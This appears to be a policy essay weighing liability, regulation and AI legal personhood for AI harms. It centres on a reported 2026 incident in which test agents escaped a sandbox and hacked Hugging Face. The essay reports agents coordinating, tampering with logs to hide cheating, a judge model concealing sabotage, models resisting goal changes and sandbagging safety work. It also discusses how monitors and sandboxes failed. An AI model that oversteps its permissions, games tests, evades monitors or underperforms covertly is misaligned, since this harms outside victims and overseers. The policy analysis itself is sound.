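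Shavell also considers a case where only the regulator knows about a danger common to all firms. If the firms underestimate the danger, liability leaves them too careless, and the regulator can correct the mistake. An agency that received incident reports from every AI laboratory might well have this kind of knowledge, but agencies may not get enough reports. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in Europe's reporting duty and warns of underreporting. It cites two incidents from May and June 2026, involving RubyGems and an Australian government health portal, that came to light only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

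The arguments so far don't justify requiring evidence about particular systems. Shavell's regulator imposes a level of care, and a law could do that by requiring every developer to hire a red team, even if nobody read the red team's report. But his regulator does badly because it can't tell firms apart. With good evidence about each system, it could set a stricter standard for the dangerous ones and leave the others alone.

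*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* reaches a similar conclusion from a concern that Ball would share. Courts make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and discourages firms from starting useful activities. So it is sometimes better to find out in advance how risky firms are, set standards accordingly, and reduce or remove the liability of firms that comply. Someone who mainly cares about innovation could therefore also want evidence before any harm occurs.

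### Who should examine the evidence

Most people couldn't understand a technical report on an AI model. Knowles and Richards accept this and don't think more explanation would help. The public are mostly subject to AI systems rather than users of them. They encounter too many systems to judge each one and usually can't opt out, so their distrust puts little market pressure on developers.

Knowles and Richards argue that people can trust the institutions that make and enforce the rules, rather than the companies. They want developers to document each system's tests, training data and intended uses in a form that expert auditors can check, and they want regulators to have the power to remove harmful systems. They also want decisions about particular systems to be published so that they can serve as precedents, much as court judgments do.

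Companies could certify themselves, and Knowles and Richards agree that companies want to protect their reputations. But self-certification is voluntary, and the public would have to depend on the good will of the companies that take part. The argument is theoretical and based on sociology, and Knowles and Richards don't test whether auditing would raise public trust. It does describe the airline passenger rather well, since she relies on a regulator to examine the aircraft.

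The regulator may let her down too. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley told Gary Marcus that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit is powerful by itself, and asked how IBM would like to face one for a hundred billion dollars. Marcus reprinted the exchange in September 2026.

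Hawley was more convincing about speed, since a company can start taking care as soon as its lawyers expect a lawsuit. Marcus was more convincing about gaps in the law, citing the example of billions of pieces of misinformation, which existing law handles one at a time, if at all. According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

Marcus's favourite comparison is also aviation, which he says needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, extended it to cars, drugs and financial services, which all have government standards, verification, investigation of incidents and liability. The comparison is good evidence that these four mechanisms can coexist, although it can't show how much each contributes. Marcus goes too far when he calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation, since Jake Moffatt recovered money from Air Canada without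 any special law on AI.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of liability can accept that evidence matters and still object to requiring developers to hand it over. They can argue that the developer knows its own model best, that outsiders would struggle to interpret its records, and that the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to collect those records and act on them. Knowles and Richards themselves doubt that elected officials know enough about the technology to write good laws. LawAI argues that critics of liability understate its particular advantages and the limits of federal regulation.

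Another advantage of courts is that they only examine cases where something went wrong. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) shows that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce than regulation, so a court can examine each case in more detail. The expense of lawsuits reduces this saving. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that delivering each dollar to a victim costs a dollar or more.

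In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks compares a testing agency to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. This is a reasonable objection to making every model wait for permission. It is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to give auditors the test results, which they could do without stopping the release.

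Private insurers might do the checking instead. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that insurers sometimes control conduct better than governments, because they have better information and compete for customers. An insurer can charge a client less for behaving safely, but to do this for AI, it would first have to examine the system.

In all these versions, someone studies the system. Under the defenders' arrangement, the developer studies it, perhaps its insurer does too, and a court does after an accident. The user has to guess what they found, and the company may have accepted a risk because it would rarely have to pay for the harm.

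### What would be enough, and why tests can mislead

The evidence a user needs depends on what the system can change and how hard the change would be to undo. DeBardeleben would ask for little evidence before letting an assistant read and summarise logs. For an agent that can alter a simulation and submit it, he wants tests of the whole deployment. Testers should propose a risky change to see whether the monitor catches it, and give the agent an ambiguous policy to see whether it stops. They should also check whether the record of a long run shows the agent's permissions expanding, and whether a bad change that someone has approved can be reversed under stress.

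Testing the model alone is not enough, because the same model can be safe in one set-up and dangerous in another. DeBardeleben thinks a modest model confined to a staging queue may be safer than a stronger one with direct access and poor logs. Knowles and Richards note that a sound component doesn't guarantee a sound system, and that a human may compensate for a biased component. Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour when it launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, but still limited Mythos, the less restricted of the two, to approved users.

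Choosing what to measure is hard. The agent that switched off the diagnostic would get full marks on a benchmark that counted finished simulations. A better test would be to plant a known instability and check whether the agent reported it, but the tester has to think of that failure first.

Ruling out rare failures also takes a very large number of trials. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, and trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Supporting the claim that it is below one in a million takes about three million such trials.

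Even then, the figure holds only if real use resembles the trials, which is unlikely for a general-purpose model. A witness before Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, said that the same model might help to discover drugs, hack computers or develop dangerous biological compounds. The witness was explaining why liability is hard to apply to such systems sector by sector, but the range of uses is also a problem for testers, who can't try everything that users will.

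Agents can also pass evaluations for the wrong reasons. DeBardeleben cites cases, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which agents cheated on its evaluations. A second AI system may not catch the cheating. In simulated experiments at Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing the record shared the objection and declined to report the sabotage. DeBardeleben concludes that reviewers need different information or a different design, because two similar models may have the same blind spot.

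The Hugging Face break-in began while OpenAI was testing an agent on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploitation and had made its models less likely to refuse. The agent escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to the benchmark. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

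DeBardeleben uses this case to argue that better alignment can't replace control over the conditions in which an agent acts. But the case also counts against his remedy, because the test environment was that kind of control and it failed. He accepts that structural trust only reduces risk, and that several safeguards can fail together if they share a weakness. He therefore wants evaluation to continue after release, when the system meets conditions that its testers didn't foresee. The first users can't benefit from the results of that evaluation, so they would be wise to start with tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

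## The case for making AI systems answerable themselves

AI systems have no money to lose partly because the law doesn't let them own any. Legislatures could change that, just as they allowed companies to hold property and appear in court under their own names. Some lawyers and AI researchers think legislatures should, at least for certain systems. If an AI agent could lose money for causing harm, people might have a reason to rely on it that didn't depend on its developer.

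### Deleting, collecting and deterring

People who talk about punishing an AI system may mean altering it, taking its assets or threatening it with a loss.

DeBardeleben regards retraining or deleting a model as engineering because it changes a piece of software, whereas a human sanction changes the future of the person who acted. Retraining or deletion can prevent further failures without being a punishment, just as replacing a faulty brake can.

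Taking assets held in an AI system's name compensates victims even if the system is indifferent to money. Maritime law already does something similar with ships. If a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it or its cargo to pay the claim (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*).

Deterrence requires more, because the system has to predict that an action will have bad consequences for it and avoid the action for that reason. DeBardeleben thinks that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. A language model often keeps nothing from one call to the next unless developers build a memory around it. Models in recent tests have resisted attempts to change their goals, which is some evidence that they have such preferences, but it doesn't show that the threat of a fine would make them more careful.

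Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "sanction" more broadly, to include removing a faulty AI and correcting its behaviour, because punishing people serves those purposes too. But the difference matters to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent. If she knows only that engineers will delete the agent after a disaster, she knows very little about whether it will cause one.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

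Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the most ambitious case for deterrence. They consider artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. They expect some of these systems to have goals their makers didn't intend.

Under current law, an AI system with its own goals would belong to the company that made it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80%. A system that understood this would already expect to be shut down, so the threat of a fine would not deter it further. Capital punishment has the same weakness, since someone who already faces execution has little to fear from committing another crime.

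Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which humans and AIs each decide whether to attack the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. In each cell below, the humans' payoff comes first.

| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
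| **Humans don't attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 by leaving each other alone. They can't avoid this outcome by signing a peace agreement, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack. Keeping the peace is then better for each side, provided that it expects the other to do the same.

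If an AI owned property, courts could also fine it in proportion to its offence, and regulators could ban it from some kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as an AI's duty not to improve its own capabilities without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, since the violation might not have hurt anyone yet.

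The figure of 1,667 trades ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth only a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − *δ*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. So if there were more than a 0.06% chance after each trade that the relationship would end, no number of trades would make peace the better choice. With one trade a day, the AI would have to expect the relationship to last more than four and a half years on average. The payoffs are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say, but their argument does need the AI to expect a long future.

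Software companies routinely retire old versions, so the law would have to restrict a developer's freedom to do so. The proposed right to sue would do this, since it covers deliberate destruction. It would also make a faulty system harder to withdraw, which is a serious disadvantage for anyone who relies on the developer.

The evidence that trade promotes peace also comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. No one knows whether AIs would respond the same way. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI powerful enough to attack with almost no loss to itself would have little reason to trade, and that property rights could help a weaker AI become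 that powerful. They still favour granting the rights early, partly to show AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

### Why a stake in survival could backfire

DeBardeleben doubts that giving an AI system a strong interest in its own survival would make it safer. Such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. He thinks penalties could deter it only if people could impose them reliably without giving it new reasons to evade control.

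Fining an AI agent for violations can also give it a reason to hide them. If people detect a violation with probability *d* and then impose a fine *F*, the agent expects to lose *d* × *F*. It can reduce that loss by behaving better or by lowering *d*. An agent that has switched off a diagnostic to finish a simulation might find it easier to edit the log than to run the simulation again. People cover up their mistakes too, but an agent may be able to rewrite every record of its work in a second, which few employees can do.

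Salib and Goldstein have a good reply for the systems they have in mind, which have long-term goals of their own. Such an AI already has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off, and rights might make it less desperate. But a bank account wouldn't deter an agent that has no such goals, and training it to care about the account could create the problem that DeBardeleben describes.

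### Electronic persons

A more modest proposal is to ensure there is money to pay victims. The European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider several ways of doing this, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. A public register would show which fund covered each robot and who had paid into it. Parliament also asked the Commission to study, as a long-term option, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The same resolution held that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

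Another option on the Parliament's list would have given manufacturers, programmers, owners and users limited liability if they contributed to a fund. Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in Roman law, where a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and was liable only up to the fund's value. They suggest a "digital peculium" for AI agents, in the form of registered capital or insurance. The precedent is uncomfortable, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) observes that some arguments for AI legal personality draw on the history of slavery.

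Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection in 2017. They argued that people would shield themselves from liability by giving the riskiest work to an AI system that is a legal person but has little money. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay for its liabilities, but they rarely do, and they may have no precedent for doing so with a new kind of legal person.

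One example is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. It ran up large debts and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states in England and lost, because their contracts were with the Council.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also pointed out that an AI could have no money left by the time anyone sued it, and that a court can't jail software instead. They accepted that very careful planning might solve some of these problems, and that a legislature can give a new legal person only some rights and duties. Their objection is therefore much weaker when the developer remains liable alongside the AI than when the AI's liability replaces the developer's.

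The European Parliament soon lost interest in electronic persons. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution it adopted by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, called legal personality for AI unnecessary because somebody has nearly always built, deployed or tampered with a system that does harm. The resolution recommended making the people who create or control the risk liable instead.

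American law is also unfavourable to AI personhood. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against recognising AI as a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending corporate-style personhood to new kinds of entity.

### An agent with a $100,000 bond

Suppose an agent that is a legal person with a $100,000 bond causes $5 million of damage. Before releasing the agent, the developer could have spent $20,000 on a precaution that would have cut the chance of this accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution would have prevented $50,000 of expected harm, so it was worth buying. Whether the developer would have bought it depends on who is liable and who put up the bond.

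| Who is liable | Who funded the bond | Victims receive | Developer loses | Precaution's expected saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | Developer | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent only | Agent, from its earnings | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent, then developer for the rest | Developer | $5 million | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Agent, then developer for the rest | Agent, from its earnings | $5 million | $4.9 million | $49,000 |

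If only the agent is liable, the victims recover 2% of their losses and the developer has no financial reason to spend $20,000 on the precaution. If the developer is liable for the rest and can afford it, the victims recover everything and the developer buys the precaution, as it would have done without the bond. The bond's main benefit is that victims can collect the first $100,000 quickly, even if the developer has gone bankrupt.

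Whatever the arrangement, the agent can't lose more than $100,000. The bond deters it only if it acts to protect its balance. Even then, the bond won't stop it from taking a risk that would earn it $150,000, and once it has done $100,000 of damage, the next $4.9 million costs it nothing. A user who wanted to rely on the bond as a deterrent would need tests showing that the agent takes more care when it has more to lose.

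Raising the bond to $5 million would protect the victims, but whoever funded it would effectively bear the full liability. A general fund that all developers paid into would also protect victims, but a careless developer would bear only a small share of the cost of its own accidents unless its contributions rose after each one.

Some recent work favours keeping a human liable for whatever the AI can't pay. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Baeyaert to give AI systems limited legal recognition in particular fields while leaving ultimate liability with people.

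### Agents without owners

The best argument for making an agent itself answerable is that there may be nobody else to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor wouldn't help this agent's victims, because the sponsor is dead. If the agent were a legal person, a court could seize its working capital or order its software "arrested", as courts do with ships.

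Personhood is less attractive when an AI system has an owner who is hard to hold responsible. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a start-up with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. If the agents did something that would be illegal for a human employee, it could be difficult to hold the founder liable. The obvious remedy is to change the law to make the founder liable, since the founder chose not to supervise the agents and would keep the profits.

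Even an agent with no owner doesn't have to become a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that would refuse any agent without a clear owner. If an agent later lost its owner, its credentials would expire and participating services would turn it away. This could stop further harm but wouldn't compensate anyone for harm already done, whereas seizing any money the agent had left would.

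An agent might also escape a sanction by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and open another. Leibo and colleagues suggest permanent records of which agent created which, and penalties for the agents or organisations that were supposed to supervise the offender. They also propose that the companies providing the underlying models check each agent's credentials and refuse to serve those under sanction. That would give an agent a strong reason to obey, if it cared about continuing to operate. But it depends on the model companies cooperating, and Leibo and colleagues assume that someone already holds those companies to account.

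## Whether pressure on a developer reaches what its system does

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is the best test so far of whether a developer's exposure to sanctions keeps its systems under control. If the threat of sanctions works on any developer, it should have worked on OpenAI, whose agents broke in. OpenAI is famous, rich and based in San Francisco, so it is easy to identify, take to court and collect a judgment from, and it had plenty of experience of lawsuits. It was also running the agents itself, so it had no separate deployer to blame, and since January California law had stopped it from blaming the agents.

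### What OpenAI's staff knew

The agents were taking the ExploitGym hacking test inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained afterwards that it had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part.

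The warnings started well before the break-in, according to OpenAI's August technical report. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a shared software service as a message board, and other cases of agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July.

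This would have been a reasonable response to a software fault, but it was a poor response to agents that had spent weeks getting around their restrictions. The report admits that the leaders handling the July incident hadn't understood that the agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it. Fear of a lawsuit can make people act on a warning, but only if the warning reaches someone with the authority to act.

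Agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. They apparently did this to pass the test, without anyone having threatened them with a fine.

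Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent, but it didn't know which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time about agents attacking the company's own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI publicly named itself the next day.

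OpenAI deserves some credit for coming forward within about a day of discovering its part in the break-in. It might soon have been identified anyway, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. But OpenAI made the discovery a week after the worst of the break-in, and only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI.

### Where OpenAI could have stopped it

The simplest precaution was to leave the tests off after 5 July until somebody understood what the agents had been doing. This required no advance in AI research. It fits Scott Bessent's remark that the labs can slow down whenever they like, and fear of liability could plausibly influence such a decision.

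OpenAI could also have watched the agents more closely. It already had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour. The purpose of the tests can't explain why OpenAI didn't use monitors, because a monitor that only raises an alarm would not have spoiled a measurement of how well the models hack, as classifiers that block hacking would have.

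Changing what the agents were inclined to do would have been harder. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack Hugging Face, and the company gained nothing when they did. But when OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for ways to cheat, and that the company had unknowingly rewarded this behaviour in training.

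The test made matters worse by including tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, because they wrongly thought that OpenAI's version of the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

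Some agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that they had no permission to do this. One agent stopped because it judged that the task didn't cover real systems outside OpenAI, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". All of them belonged to OpenAI and exposed it to the same lawsuits, so the amount it stood to lose doesn't explain why some agents refused and others continued.

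A defender of liability would reply that the threat of it is meant to push the company to put its agents in safer conditions. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

That is a large improvement, but the number of agents matters too. Suppose that each agent has a 7% chance of misbehaving, roughly the share that took part in July, and that better conditions cut this to 0.07%. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of 10,000 misbehaves is

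1 − (1 − 0.0007)^10,000 ≈ 99.9%.

To get this below 1%, the developer would need to reduce the chance for each agent to about one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, because the July agents shared discoveries and instructions and so were not independent. If anything, sharing makes a single bad agent more dangerous. A developer running agents on this scale can't rely only on the agents behaving well, however much it would lose if they didn't. It also needs a sandbox the agents can't escape and someone monitoring the run who can stop it.

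### Who could hold OpenAI liable

Hugging Face was the obvious party to sue, but it showed little interest in doing so. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked instead for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared later that month. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and had offered the company special access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence, so a lawsuit could have hurt Hugging Face too. The threat of damages is much weaker when the victim would rather do business with the developer than sue it.

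Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST accuses the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law and brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It wants an injunction rather than damages. The court order would forbid OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

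In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. An injunction could do this by raising the penalty for a second break-in, since a court can punish a company for disobeying its orders. But it would penalize OpenAI little for the first break-in, and OpenAI would still have to work out how to make its agents comply.

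Intent is also a problem for the case. Lawmakers wrote hacking statutes with human hackers in mind. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins describes the offence as "that you knowingly hack a website". OpenAI's agents, not its employees, picked Hugging Face as a target. Some of the agents apparently recognised that they had no permission, but a prosecutor can't charge software. This is why Gabriel Weil warned that no one might be liable.

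LASST tries to close the gap by alleging that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness roughly means suspecting the truth and taking care not to confirm it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the complaint as saying that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. The company's timeline partly supports this, since staff had seen agents misbehaving in May and June. It is weaker evidence of wilful blindness, because the people who restarted the tests may not have known what their colleagues had seen.

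Negligence doesn't require intent. The same confusion that helps OpenAI deny it knew what would happen would count against it here, because a company's failure to pass on its own warnings is hard to defend against a charge of carelessness. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that state negligence and product liability claims might be available, along with claims under laws against unfair or deceptive practices. He expected the courts to produce confusing decisions and thought a clear statute would be better. Weil's warning is therefore most convincing about criminal law, since a civil claim might succeed if someone with a real loss were willing to bring it.

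The main legal routes differ in what somebody would have to prove.

| Route | What someone would have to prove about OpenAI | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law | That it intended the unauthorised access | In force |
| LASST's claim | That it knowingly caused the access or was wilfully blind, or that its practices were unfair | Filed in September |
| Negligence | That it failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss | In force, but Hugging Face seemed unlikely to sue |
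| Hawley–Murphy bill, for developers | That it lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known its agents could hack | Introduced |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | That its system caused the harm, even if it took reasonable care | Draft |

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the federal hacking law and treat operators separately from developers (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agents were able to hack.

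A rule like this would fit the July break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they did it. The dispute would be over whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the missing monitors would be central. The bill also carries criminal penalties, and Murphy said executives might go to prison. That could matter a great deal at a company rich enough to treat damages as a business expense. Criminal penalties are also closer to Joanna Bryson's idea of deterrence, which depends on people who can suffer.

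*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hugging Face was a third party because it had no part in OpenAI's tests and probably didn't know about them. Under strict liability, it wouldn't have to show which warnings reached which manager. Ohm also recommended strict liability, but for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, which might not include a break-in at a company like Hugging Face.

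Both proposals face obstacles. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of his own party, which worry about falling behind China. The day before his hearing, President Trump had AI executives sign a set of safety commitments that he called "morally binding". It is somewhat inconsistent to say that liability will keep AI safe while declining to support a law that would establish who is liable. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Constitution also bans retroactive criminal laws, so no new offence could apply to what happened in July.

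Other plaintiffs want the courts to stop development. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing its technology further. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If a court granted their request, it would certainly affect what AI systems do, because companies could not build the most advanced ones. But this would be closer to a ban than to the usual pressure of having to pay for damage, and it would require far more of a judge than awarding Hugging Face compensation would.

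In Europe, a regulator can act without waiting for a victim. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict their access to the European market.

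Those are serious penalties for a company of OpenAI's size, but it isn't clear that they apply. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. OpenAI never planned to sell the prototype that caused most of the damage, which supports their argument. If the lawyers are right, the rules cover models on the market but not the more dangerous ones in the laboratory.

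### Too little effect or too little exposure

One reading of these events is that OpenAI's exposure to liability didn't restrain it. The company had the money, reputation and fixed address that supporters of liability want a developer to have, and it still restarted the tests. The strongest evidence for this reading comes from before the break-in: staff had several warnings, the company already owned monitors it could have used, and waiting a few more weeks would have been cheaper than what followed. The break-in alone wouldn't prove much, since even a developer that takes every sensible precaution will sometimes be unlucky.

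The other reading is that OpenAI had little to fear, so the break-in is almost no evidence of how a developer would behave under a real threat. In Shavell's terms, OpenAI could pay for the harm but was unlikely to have to. It might therefore have left its monitors off for the same reason that the developer in the earlier example didn't hire a red team, even if it feared lawsuits as much as anyone could reasonably expect.

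OpenAI's safeguards fit this second reading fairly well. The company gave customers the protective software but left it out of the tests, which mainly put outsiders at risk. Customers can cancel, complain or sue, but Hugging Face could do little about tests it didn't know were happening. The omission may have had more innocent causes, since the company wanted to measure its models without restrictions and its engineers probably trusted the sandbox. If they thought a break-in was nearly impossible, a heavier penalty would have changed their minds only if it had made them check the sandbox.

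The second reading is more persuasive as an account of the law, since so many experts couldn't say who was liable. But it doesn't help David Sacks, because if OpenAI had little to fear from breaking into another company, the discipline he describes was missing where it was needed. The reading fits Weil and Trahan's position better, since they want to strengthen the threat of liability.

They would predict that developers facing clear liability would watch their internal tests as closely as their products. A regulator could check this by comparing how closely developers monitor such tests, and how many escapes occur, before and after a new law. The comparison would need good incident reports, and Senator Andy Kim warned at the hearing that many incidents may never become public. Until someone makes that comparison, the case for liability in this area rests on theory. Anyone who relied on that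 theory in July would have been wrong about OpenAI, though the break-in doesn't refute it.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype and locked its parameters away. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company began building more isolated sandboxes and required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should now pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff might well have stopped the run on 27 June.

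These measures mostly change the conditions in which agents work. OpenAI is also trying to change the agents, by rewarding them for stopping when a task is impossible and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is uncertain how well such training works. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items when testers presented coding work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse on the work presented as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company couldn't find the exact cause, so a larger fine would probably have done little except give it a stronger reason to keep looking.

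The lawsuits and bills described above can't have directly caused OpenAI's changes, because it announced the main ones on 26 August, more than a month before LASST sued or Hawley and Murphy announced their bill. But the company may have been trying to head off lawsuits, and it had outside lawyers working on the response. Companies often act before anyone sues them, and a defender of liability can fairly count that as deterrence.

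But OpenAI had other reasons to make these changes. The agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters and reached secrets stored in the cloud, so it needed better containment to protect itself even if it faced no legal consequences over Hugging Face. It also said that it was preparing for Astra, which would be more capable. By its own account, the changes significantly hindered its research. A company might accept that out of fear, prudence or genuine alarm, and we can't tell which from the timing.

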